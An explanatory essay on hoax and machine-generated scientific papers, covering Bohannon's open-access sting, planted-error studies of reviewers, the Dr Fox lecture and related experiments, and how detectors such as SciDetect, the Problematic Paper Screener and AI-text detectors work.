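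The *Journal of Natural Pharmaceuticals* is one of these doubtful cases. It asked for a longer abstract and different reference formats, then accepted the paper after 51 days without mentioning the science. Its editor-in-chief said he had let staff run the journal for two years. The *European Journal of Chemistry* also accepted the paper after a superficial review. Its editor saw this as a breakdown in trust rather than a failure of peer review, because journals believe what authors tell them. Trust could explain why a reviewer accepts invented data, but not why a reviewer overlooks a graph that contradicts its caption.

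Any estimate of how often journals ignore objections depends on how we count the 70 journals that rejected the paper without any sign of review. Bohannon credits their editors with good quality control. Some of them surely did spot the faults, but the 70 include *Neurosurgical Focus* and the *Iranian Endodontic Journal*, which could have rejected a paper about lichens and cancer as off topic without examining its controls. If we assume every rejection means someone noticed the faults, then readers noticed them at 114 journals, and 16 of those (14%) accepted the paper anyway. If we count only the 36 journals where someone put a scientific objection in writing, the figure is 44%. The higher figure is more useful because it measures how often a journal accepts the paper after its editor has received an objection.

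Some of those 16 editors may not have overruled anyone. Bohannon answered scientific criticism with a cosmetic revision, and a reviewer or editor who checked it carelessly could have believed he had fixed the problem. A clearer case of an editor overruling a reviewer came before the sting. Maria Raimo, a chemist in Naples, had agreed to review for a journal from one of the publishers Bohannon was looking into. The one paper it sent her was so poor she thought it was a joke. She protested to the editor-in-chief, but the journal published the paper anyway. More than a year later, it still listed her as a reviewer, although she had asked to be removed.

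The table also allows a rough estimate of how much compulsory review would have helped. Of the 103 journals that showed some sign of review, 75 (73%) accepted the paper. If the 82 journals that accepted it without review had reviewed it equally well, about 60 would still have accepted it, and total acceptances would have fallen only from 157 to about 135. Even this small improvement may be an overestimate, because journals that skip review would probably do it worse than average if required to.

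### The missing comparison group

Bohannon sent no papers to subscription journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) reports that critics soon objected to this, because without a comparison group nobody can tell whether open-access journals vet papers worse than subscription journals do. The biologist David Roos, whose complaint about a publisher had prompted the investigation, told Bohannon he strongly suspected that subscription journals would give the same result. A published comment on the article, *The Science Peer Review Sting*, agreed that the comparison was missing but predicted that open-access journals would still have accepted more.

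*The open access hoax and other failures of peer review*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says that prestigious subscription journals publish plenty of bad papers too, but typically ones with exciting claims and basic flaws, not "meaningless sham papers" with random names in the blanks. The phrase "meaningless sham papers" fits SCIgen's output better than Bohannon's papers, which had a definite claim, definite experiments, and the kind of flaws that occur in real research. If prestigious journals publish flawed papers when the claims are exciting, testing them with a deliberately boring paper could understate how often they get things wrong.

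The objection defeats any claim that charging authors caused the acceptances. It matters much less for whether anyone read the paper, because the division between unread papers, missed faults and ignored reviewer objections describes only the journals Bohannon tested.

### Reviewers who did read

Hoaxes give little information about how well a conscientious reviewer performs, because many of the papers may never have been read by one. A planted-error experiment measures this better. Researchers insert known flaws into a paper, send it to a journal's regular reviewers and count how many flaws each reviewer mentions. Three medical experiments of this kind used journals with functioning peer review.

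Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, those reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. The experiment was mainly designed to test whether hiding the authors' names, or making reviewers sign their reports, would improve the reviews. Neither helped reviewers find more of the weaknesses.

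For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug, gave it ten major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who returned 203 reports. The 117 who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted revisions had found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17%. About two-thirds of all the reviewers failed to realise that the results didn't support the conclusions.

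In the largest of the three experiments, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a training course, a self-taught training package or no training. Each group received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.7 and 3.0 in the other two, with little difference between the trained and untrained groups.

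| Experiment | Reviewers | Main errors planted | Average found | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 | 66% |
| Schroter and colleagues (first paper) | 607 | 9 | 2.6 | 71% |

The average for Baxt and colleagues combines their three groups of reviewers, weighted by size.

Reviewers at respectable medical journals missed about seven in ten of the serious errors. But a reviewer doesn't need to find all ten errors to reject a paper, and only 15 of the reviewers in Baxt's experiment recommended accepting theirs. The miss rates may also be somewhat too high, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to write down the rest. Most flawed papers don't contain ten major errors, though, and when a paper has only one, a reviewer with a 71% chance of missing it will usually find nothing wrong.

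These results give a rough standard for judging Bohannon's reviewers. If a reviewer has a 71% chance of missing each major error, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will miss all three faults in his experiments 0.71³ = 36% of the time. Among the journals that showed some sign of review, 67 out of 103 (65%) produced only superficial comments. The two kinds of paper weren't equally difficult, but Bohannon had tried to make his faults easy to find, so his reviewers should have missed all three less than 36% of the time. They did much worse, which suggests that many of them hadn't really read the paper.

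Dissatisfaction with reviewers has persisted since these experiments. Aczel (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, notes that researchers partly blame too little scrutiny by reviewers for the rise in scientific fraud and the failure of many published results to replicate.

### How hoaxers choose their targets

Hoaxers' preference for suspect venues and their silence about failures both make acceptance of nonsense look more common than it is.

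Eldredge was open about choosing a suspect venue. A commenter on The Aperiodical's *Advances in pure nonsense* (2012) noted that he had written on his Mathgen page that there were many "shady journals" and invited visitors to try one. He said afterwards that he wanted to expose a "particularly dismal sector" of academic publishing and thought mathematics itself was sound. Bunn also concluded that the hoax discredited one journal and not the field. Another commenter at The Aperiodical, who worked in academic publishing, wrote that her employer rejected around 70% of submissions and would easily have spotted such a paper. She guessed that this was why nobody had sent it there, so her claim may be right but was untested.

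The effect of unreported failures can be large. Let *a* be the share of hoax papers that venues accept, *s* the chance that a hoaxer announces a success, and *f* the chance that a hoaxer announces a failure. Then the share of successes among the hoaxes that the public hears about is:

*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Suppose that venues accept one hoax in ten, and that hoaxers announce 90% of their successes but only 2% of their failures. Successes would then make up 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.018), or 83%, of publicised hoaxes, even though venues rejected most hoaxes. The few known failures mostly come from people who also had a success to report, such as the MIT students and Philip Davis.

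Shrime and Bohannon avoided this distortion by reporting every submission. Bohannon also reduced the bias towards suspect venues by taking only some of his targets from a list of suspect publishers. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the DOAJ. The DOAJ figure is the closest these hoaxes come to an acceptance rate for journals that nobody had singled out as suspicious. But it covers only English-language journals that charged authors. It also gives Hindawi, which had 559 journals and whose reviewers caught the faults, the same weight as a publisher with one small journal.

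## Why would a competent reader accept text that means nothing?

Some reviewers who passed generated papers had at least opened them. Stan Kelly-Bootle, a veteran programmer and columnist, suggested in ACM Queue in 2005 that a reader who can't make sense of such a paper may assume its subject falls "just outside the reader's knowledge base". His column appeared a few months after WMSCI accepted "Rooter". The conferences may also be at fault, since one that covers a very wide range of subjects can easily send a paper to reviewers who don't know the field.

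Kelly-Bootle tested his explanation on himself. One sentence in "Rooter" connects Smalltalk, a programming language, with rasterization, which turns shapes into pixels. He remembered that Smalltalk came from the Xerox PARC laboratory, where people had no doubt also worked on rasterization, so he thought the sentence might mean something. But SCIgen had put the two words together at random. Someone who had never heard of Xerox PARC couldn't have justified the sentence that way, so a little knowledge can make nonsense easier to accept.

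"Rooter" itself is a poor test of either explanation, because nobody reviewed it. But the two fit together well, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one submission in 100 is nonsense, which no reader can follow. A specialist also fails to follow 5% of sound papers, and an outsider fails to follow 80% of them. The chance that a paper is nonsense, given that the reader can't follow it, is then:

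- for the specialist, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%
- for the outsider, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.80) = 1.2%

An outsider who can't understand a paper and blames their own ignorance will be right nearly 99 times in 100. Their mistake is to recommend acceptance instead of telling the editor that they are the wrong person to ask. A specialist who can't understand the paper has a good reason to look harder.

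Outsiders can't solve this problem by rejecting whatever they can't follow, because they would turn away about 79 sound papers for each piece of nonsense. Kelly-Bootle gives the example of a leading journal that rejected a pioneering paper by the mathematician D. E. Littlewood as incomprehensible.

If both explanations are right, people should think well of nonsense outside their own field and badly of nonsense within it. Few experiments have tested exactly that, but several have tested something similar.

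### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1970, an actor playing Dr Myron L. Fox gave a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to a small group of American university teachers. He talked for an hour and answered questions for another half hour. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of forty years of research on the lecture, describes how Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly prepared it by filling a popular article on game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, with invented terms, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups. The three audiences had 11, 11 and 33 members, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

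Everyone who filled in the questionnaire said Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% found him well organised, according to the statistics magazine Significance. Nobody realised the lecture was nonsense. The listeners were psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, who were experts in their own work but not in game theory. This is the situation the Labbés describe.

Naftulin and colleagues concluded in 1973 that the lecture had given people an illusion of having learned, but they hadn't asked anyone about learning and had no comparison group. Ware and Reed Williams soon ran a better experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). They had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, with a lively and a flat version of lectures making 26, 14 and 4 substantive points. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated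 it and took a 26-question test.

| Average score | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, lively delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test, lively delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

With flat delivery, cutting the content from 26 items to 4 lowered the average rating by 14 points, or about one standard deviation. With lively delivery, the same cut lowered the rating by only 4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. About 35 students watched each lecture, too few to detect a difference of that size reliably, so lively delivery may have weakened the effect of content without eliminating it.

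Students also did better on the test after a lively lecture than after a flat one with the same script, so their preference for liveliness was not simply a mistake. Even the emptiest lecture had some meaning, though not much, since it made four real points among the stories and digressions.

For *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to university students and tried to eliminate the effect. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture*, they removed the introduction that presented Dr Fox as a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, and warned students that people tend to agree with questionnaire statements. The students still rated him favourably every time.

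Then Peer and Babad asked whether the students had learned anything, and most said no. Kurtz says "almost all" said no, but Strømsø looked at the detailed results and found that about 30% thought they had learned something. One group included students who had studied game theory, and in conversation these students called the content meaningless but still found Dr Fox engaging and entertaining.

So a favourable rating doesn't show that nonsense fooled anyone. The original questionnaire mostly asked about the performance, and people answered those questions honestly. If a review form asks whether a paper is clear and well organised, a reviewer who learned nothing from it could also honestly say yes. Asking directly about learning helped most of the students but not all. The group who knew game theory gives some support to the idea that nonsense gets past people who don't know the field, but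 conversations with a few students are much weaker evidence than a comparison of ratings.

### Does difficult writing impress experts?

Few of these experiments asked people to judge research in their own field, but J. Scott Armstrong, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran a small one that did. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four published papers in easier language, trying to keep the content the same, and also wrote harder versions of two of them. Thirty-two management professors, over 87% of whom had refereed for journals, then rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it or where it had appeared.

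| Topic of the passage | Easier | Original | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The professors gave the easier versions an average of 3.3 and the originals 4.1. Armstrong took this as modest support for the idea that academics admire what they can't understand. But his two harder versions both scored slightly below the originals, which doesn't fit that idea. The easier versions were much simpler than anything in the journals he had examined, so the professors may have marked them down for not sounding like management papers. A preference for familiar-sounding text would help a program like SCIgen at least as much as admiration for obscure text would, because SCIgen's sentence patterns copy the ordinary sound of its field.

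The professors had only a concluding passage, with no data or methods, so they couldn't have tested the claims. The experiment therefore shows that style influences experts who have little else to judge by, but not that it would outweigh evidence if they had it.

Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician, changed the apparent content instead of the style. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, and the sentence contained an equation that made no sense in its new context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation as better research. Chance alone would give 50%, but about 62% of those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences preferred it, compared with 46% of those with degrees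 in mathematics, science or technology.

This is the closest match to Kelly-Bootle's explanation, since only the people with less mathematical training gave the equation the benefit of the doubt. The relevant expertise was in mathematics, though, and Eriksson's participants weren't necessarily experts in the subjects of the two papers. With fewer than a hundred people in each of these groups, either percentage could easily be off by ten points. Because the rest of each abstract was genuine, the experiment is better evidence of how a nonsensical addition affects readers' judgment of a real paper than of how they would judge a paper that is nonsense throughout.

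Gordon Pennycook and colleagues used pure nonsense in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015). They took sentences from two websites that put random buzzwords into grammatical patterns, much as SCIgen does. One was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". About 280 undergraduates rated ten such sentences for profundity on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Further samples recruited online gave similar results. People who did better on tests of analytic thinking gave lower ratings, and researchers in Sweden, Slovakia and other countries have since found related patterns.

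None of these participants took part as experts, and it isn't clear what an expert in such sentences would be. Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that a random sentence can still prompt a worthwhile thought in its reader. That is a reasonable defence of an aphorism, but not of a paper that reports the throughput of a computer network, because the reader's thoughts can't supply the missing measurements.

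### Trust in the source

The anthropologist Dan Sperber used the term "guru effect" for how obscure writing from an admired thinker can pass as deep. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), he starts from ordinary conversation, where listeners assume that what they are told is worth the effort of understanding. When a respected authority is hard to follow, they expect a large reward for a large effort. If they still don't understand, they can keep trusting the speaker by deciding that the idea must be profound. Other people then take their admiration as further evidence that the thinker deserves it.

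Armstrong had proposed a different motive thirty years earlier. People who spend time on something incomprehensible may decide that the author is brilliant in order to justify that time. Neither his experiment nor Dr Fox's lecture distinguishes between the two motives.

Trust in the source affects how people judge nonsense. In a 2022 paper on what they call the "Einstein effect", Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people found the scientist more credible. But Peer and Babad's students liked Dr Fox just as much when nobody told them he was an authority, so a speaker doesn't need a famous name to get a good rating.

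The guru effect is a poor explanation of how SCIgen papers got past reviewers, because the authors were mostly unknown. It applies better to people who later find the papers in a database such as IEEE Xplore, where the publisher's name suggests that someone competent has already checked them.

The Dr Fox study's own history also gives some support to Sperber's point about admiration spreading from person to person. Mikhail Simkin, who studies how scientists cite one another, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the study. Of the 48 who answered, only five had watched the film, as Kurtz reports. Babad admitted that he too had cited the study before seeing the film, and said that watching it changed his opinion. A person can cite a paper responsibly without watching its footage, especially when it is hard to get. Still, hundreds of citations look like hundreds of independent judgements, and most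 of Simkin's respondents had never seen the lecture.

### When judging by the surface makes sense

Learning to write like a specialist normally takes years of work in the field, so people who can do it usually know something about the subject. That makes fluency a reasonable clue to soundness. Take some more invented numbers. Half of all submissions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones are fluent, compared with 30% of the unsound ones. The chance that a fluent paper is sound is:

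(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

A glance at the prose has raised the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%, at almost no cost. Now suppose that a generator makes every unsound paper fluent, while everything else stays the same:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 47%

The reader is just as careful as before, but fluency no longer helps identify sound papers. It is now slightly more common in nonsense, because every clumsy paper is sound. Someone who accepts only fluent papers would go from accepting 30% of the nonsense to accepting all of it. They would still reject 10% of sound papers, so complaints from good authors wouldn't reveal the problem.

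The loss is gradual if only some people use the generator. If it makes half of the unsound papers fluent, and 30% of the rest are fluent anyway, then 65% of unsound papers are fluent and a fluent paper has a 58% chance of being sound. A generator also makes unsound papers easier to produce. If there are two unsound submissions for every sound one, and all the unsound ones are fluent, a fluent paper's chance of being sound falls to 31%.

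Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen papers made up about one in 13,000 computer science papers, so fluency remained nearly as useful a signal for an ordinary reviewer as it had been before. This makes relying on fluency easier to defend, but it also makes the habit harder to lose, since most reviewers would never see a paper for which it failed. However, this only excuses using fluency to form a first impression, and a reviewer who accepted a SCIgen paper had relied on it for the whole decision.

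### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments reproduced the time pressure reviewers work under. Participants judged a few sentences or sat through an hour-long lecture, while an ICLR reviewer may have four long papers to assess alongside a regular job. With less time, reviewers presumably rely more on a text's surface features. But the lecture was harder to judge in one respect, because listeners, unlike reviewers, couldn't go back over a confusing passage.

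Participants also faced no penalty for thinking well of nonsense. Strømsø reviews some follow-ups to the Dr Fox study that looked at incentives and had conflicting results. Williams and Ware told some students before the lecture that they could earn money for correct answers on the test. When Herbert Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data in 1982, they found that only content mattered to these students, while lively delivery influenced the ratings and test scores of the others. But in a 1979 experiment by Raymond Perry and colleagues, lively delivery made up for poor content in only one of four groups, and students in that group had the incentive of extra course credit but hadn't studied the reading material.

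Another experiment from 1979 comes closer to a reviewer's position. Meier and Feldhusen told some students that their ratings would help decide whether the lecturer got a promotion, and told others that the lecturer would use them to improve. The stated purpose made no difference to the ratings. In peer review too, the judgement matters a great deal to the author and very little to the reviewer. A reviewer who recommends nonsense usually stays anonymous and rarely hears about it again.

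The experiments provide the least evidence about embarrassment, because participants can give an opinion on a questionnaire without revealing whether they understood the text. A reviewer who tells an editor "I couldn't follow this" risks looking incompetent in a field the editor thought they knew, and the risk is greater if they suspect that other reviewers had no trouble. Criticising the presentation is safer. The referee who remarked that Eldredge's Mathgen paper was full of unexplained notation may have been admitting that they couldn't follow it, in a way that let the editor treat the problem as something the author could fix.

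## How do the detectors work, and what do they miss?

Cyril Labbé and his colleagues identified concealed SCIgen papers by comparing the words in a suspect paper with those in papers they had generated themselves, so they didn't have to follow the suspect paper's arguments. Their measure, the inter-textual distance, ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on which words two texts use and how often they use them. It is 0 if the texts use the same words equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

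### Measuring the distance between two texts

Labbé and colleagues give the calculation in an appendix. It takes four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each text.
2. Scale the counts for the longer text down, so that both texts have the same total.
3. For each word, find the difference between the two counts, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and add up the differences.
4. Divide the sum by the combined length of the two texts after scaling.

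If text A is the shorter, with *N*<sub>A</sub> words, and *F* is the number of times a word occurs, the distance is:

*D* = Σ |*F*<sub>A</sub> − *F*<sub>B</sub> × *N*<sub>A</sub>/*N*<sub>B</sub>| / 2*N*<sub>A</sub>

For example, let A be "the network sends the data" and B be "the server sends the data and the client sends data". A has five words and B has ten, so we halve each word's count in B.

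| Word | Count in A | Count in B | B after scaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sends | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| server | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| client | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The distance is 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.3, which means that 30% of the words differ and 70% match.

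Genre affects the distance most, followed by author, subject and period. Two computer-science papers that are unusually close probably share an author and a topic. Word order has no effect, so "the server trusts the client" and "the client trusts the server" have a distance of 0, although they make different claims.

### The nearest-neighbour test

To check a new paper, a program calculates its distance from every paper in a collection of known SCIgen output and keeps the smallest result. If that is below a set threshold, the program flags the paper. Labbé (2024), in *Détection d’articles scientifiques générés automatiquement*, a set of lecture slides, writes the rule in one line. For a paper *t* and known fakes *f*:

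flag *t* if min *D*(*t*, *f*) < threshold

The suggested threshold is 0.55. In tests, the rule caught all 236 SCIgen papers and all 414 papers from a version of the program adapted to physics. It wrongly flagged only one English-language paper among about 15,000 papers from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post work before peer review.

A test with no misses in 236 papers makes a miss rate much above 1% unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The false alarm rate was about 1 in 15,000, based on a single false alarm. Labbé's slides give a risk of error below 1 in 100,000, and one case is too little evidence to contradict that.

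The difference matters because only about 75 in every million computing papers come from SCIgen. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 15,000, the test would also flag about 67 genuine papers per million, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. At 1 in 100,000, it would flag about ten genuine papers, and 88% of its flags would be right. Either way, a person could easily check all the papers flagged per million.

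### Why SCIgen is easy for a program to recognise

SCIgen has a limited stock of words and sentence patterns and uses them in every paper. Labbé and colleagues measured vocabulary as the average number of different words in a stretch of 10,000:

| Source | Different words per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Real computer-science papers | 2,178 |
| SCIgen | 1,539 |
| Physics version of SCIgen | 1,433 |
| Mathgen | 1,254 |
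| A generator of grant proposals | 603 |

SCIgen uses about three different words for every four that real authors use. Its sentences are shorter, averaging 13.7 words compared with 17.3, and their lengths cluster around the average. Real authors write many short sentences and some very long ones.

All SCIgen papers come from one set of rules, so in the distance calculation they look like the work of a single author who always writes about the same thing. They are close to one another and an average of 0.62 from real papers, which is further than real papers on similar subjects normally are from each other.

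Text by a person who writes very uniformly can look similar to generated text. When Labbé and colleagues grouped texts by distance, Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses were about as close together as some of the generators' papers. The nearest-neighbour test wouldn't flag the addresses, since they aren't close to SCIgen's papers, but uniformity alone is poor evidence that a machine wrote a text.

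### Opposite blind spots

Labbé and colleagues included the addresses in the comparison because they had also used them to train a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few words before it. They ran a clustering program on two of the chain's texts, five real addresses, 12 real computer-science papers and the output of several grammar-based generators. The program joins the two closest texts into a group, calculates the group's average distance from everything else, then joins the next closest pair, and repeats this until all the texts are in one tree.

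The SCIgen papers formed a separate branch, far from the real papers, but the two Markov texts were grouped with the real addresses. A Markov chain produces word counts close to those of its source, even when its sentences make little sense. Labbé and colleagues also tried ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words and word sequences, but it didn't separate the Markov texts from the real addresses either.

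Human readers, by contrast, find the Markov text easier to spot than SCIgen's, because they soon notice its broken grammar. Labbé and colleagues conclude that a "routine and non-attentive reader" may well miss SCIgen's grammatical sentences.

| Kind of text | Program that compares word counts | Inattentive reader |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based, such as SCIgen | Spots it easily | Often misses it |
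| Markov chain | Groups it with its genuine source | Spots it easily |

The evidence for this table is uneven. There were only two Markov texts, they imitated speeches rather than papers, and the comparison included the real speeches used to train the chain. Labbé and colleagues didn't test readers. They inferred what readers miss from the SCIgen papers that conferences had accepted, and some of those conferences may not have had anyone read the submissions.

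The program's formula ignores word order, though, so this weakness doesn't depend on the experiment. If all the words in a genuine paper were shuffled, the result would be at distance 0 from the original and would pass the nearest-neighbour test whenever the original did, but anyone who looked at it would reject it at once. Adding the word "not" to the main conclusion would also barely change the distance, and a hurried reader might miss it too.

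An editor who ran the program and skimmed each paper would therefore catch both SCIgen papers and Markov texts. But neither check tests meaning, so a paper with normal vocabulary, correct grammar and false claims would pass both.

### From the laboratory to publishers

SciDetect, which Springer released in 2015, compares each manuscript with a collection of known fakes from SCIgen, Mathgen and the physics generator. Users can adjust how close a match has to be and add examples from new generators. In the press release, *Springer and Université Joseph Fourier release SciDetect to discover fake scientific papers* (2015), Labbé says that software "cannot supplant peer reviews".

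A fraudster could get past SciDetect by mixing generated passages with ordinary text. Suppose that a pure SCIgen paper is 0.40 from its nearest known fake and that genuine text is 0.62 from it. If SCIgen wrote a fifth of a paper, the distance for the whole could be as high as:

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.58

That is above the 0.55 threshold, so the paper would pass. The 2021 IEEE paper from Kazakhstan may have been such a mixture.

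Springer Nature, which by then included Springer, released a successor called PySciDetect in March 2022. It can find smaller passages of fake text but still works by measuring similarity to known fakes, according to *Springer Nature and Université Grenoble Alpes release free enhanced integrity software* (2022). The publisher had already scanned more than 3.8 million articles and 2.5 million book chapters with the original program. The announcement doesn't give the number of fakes found, so it is hard to judge how useful the scanning was.

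arXiv took a slightly different approach. It was receiving about 500 papers a day in 2014 and screened them automatically for unusual patterns of words, as insideBIGDATA's *Machine Learning Identifies Fake Research Papers* (2014) explains. Much of the evidence came from very common words such as "and", "the" and "of". Authors rarely think about how often they use these, and the frequencies don't depend much on the subject. On a plot of such frequencies, generated papers formed tight clusters well apart from human ones.

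A screen that looks for anything unusual might catch a generator nobody has seen before, which is an advantage over SciDetect. But it can also flag a real author with an odd style. And it can miss generated papers, since Labbé's slides include a Mathgen paper that appeared on arXiv in 2022.

### Searching for stock phrases

All these programs need the full text of every paper they check, and outsiders can't download whole subscription databases. For their 2021 census, Cabanac and Labbé instead picked characteristic phrases from SCIgen's rules by hand and looked for them with search engines that had already indexed the papers.

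The Problematic Paper Screener, the website that grew out of this work, publishes these phrases, which it calls fingerprints. Its *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 257 for SCIgen. The words "this may or may not actually hold in reality" retrieve 109 papers, and "Motorola bag telephone" retrieves 40. Where SCIgen fills a blank mid-sentence, the search uses the fixed words on either side.

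Mathgen papers are harder to search for because mathematicians use the same stock phrases. "The converse is obvious" could also appear in a genuine paper, so the Screener looks for papers that contain two or three such phrases, using a list of 5,737 combinations.

The SCIgen search had a precision of 83.6%, meaning that about 84 of every 100 papers it flagged were from SCIgen. Precision doesn't measure how many SCIgen papers the search missed, and nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Papers that publishers had already removed can't be used to estimate the number missed, since most had probably disappeared from the databases before anyone searched.

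This method has a narrower range than the distance calculation. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) points out that it can find only papers from grammar-based generators. Someone could also evade it by rewording the stock sentences, which the Screener lists publicly so that journals can check manuscripts before accepting them. Publishing the list seems a reasonable trade-off, since so many of the people submitting SCIgen papers hadn't edited them.

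### Tortured phrases

Some authors copy a published paper and use software to replace its words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers won't recognise it. The software also replaces technical terms that have no synonyms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) called the results "tortured phrases", which is also the title of their paper. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", "big data" becomes "colossal information", and "ant colony", the name of an optimisation method, becomes "underground creepy crawly state".

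They found the first examples by chance and used those to find more. In May 2021 they searched for 30 phrases, and the journal with the most matches was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, published by Elsevier. Any attentive specialist should have questioned "counterfeit consciousness", so these papers probably weren't hard to judge. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, which suggests that few people tried to judge them.

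A tortured phrase is evidence that someone stole and disguised a text, but it doesn't show whether the results are true. Labbé's slides include an abstract copied from a paper that sorted Turkish tweets by topic using several methods, including one called a random forest. The copy calls this method an "arbitrary timberland" but reports the same accuracies as the original, 89.97% for tweets about finance and 84.02% for football. If those figures were right in the original, they are still right in the copy.

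The Screener's list had 276 tortured phrases in 2022, which it used to find 1,694 problematic papers, according to *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022). The list has since grown to 6,545 phrases, some of which are unreliable. For example, it includes "corvus corone", marked with a question mark, as a possible garbling of "crow search algorithm". The phrase retrieves 4,621 papers, but it is also the scientific name of the carrion crow, so ornithologists have good reason to use it.

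People assess whether each flagged paper is problematic or genuine. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its administrators also prefer new phrases that cause few false alarms.

Even searching for a list of known phrases is less exact than it sounds. For *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues wrote a second program that looked for the Screener's phrases directly in the text of articles from the publisher Hindawi, instead of through a search engine. The two programs flagged 3,371 articles in total, but only 1,948 of these (58%) were flagged by both. The researchers examined 200 results and counted 100 as correct, 48 as false alarms and 52 as misses. Some false alarms came from how the search engine handled special characters, and some misses came from phrases in figures and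 tables, which the new program ignored. A result counted as correct if both programs had found the same phrase in the same article, so the study measured how well the programs matched the list, not how many articles were fraudulent.

Springer Nature built a detector from the Screener's list in 2025. If the detector finds several tortured phrases in a manuscript, the publisher withdraws the submission, according to *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025). Requiring several phrases should protect most honest authors from a chance match. The detector won't catch people who switch to better software, because a modern language model asked to reword a paper would probably keep the term "random forest".

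### Detectors of text from language models

Detectors of language-model text look for many small differences from human writing, none of which proves much alone. They can't rely on searching for stock sentences, because a language model doesn't work from a short list of them.

Springer Nature's detector, formerly called Geppetto, splits a paper into sections, checks how consistent the text is in each, and scores the probability that AI generated it. A person then checks any paper with a high score. In 2025 the publisher gave the tool to an industry body for other publishers to use, and its announcement, *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025), says the tool has caught hundreds of fake papers. The announcement includes no error rates, and The Decoder's *Springer Nature cracks down on AI research fraud using AI tools* noted that the publisher hadn't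 explained in detail how the tool works. The number of papers caught doesn't measure how many fakes got through or how many honest authors had to answer questions.

Researchers know more about two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, because outsiders can test them. Both do very well when a text is written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested them on 200 texts of each kind, and neither made a mistake.

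In the largest recent test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Pangram 4.1 detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One member of the team works for the company that makes Pangram, but the figures are in line with the independent results.

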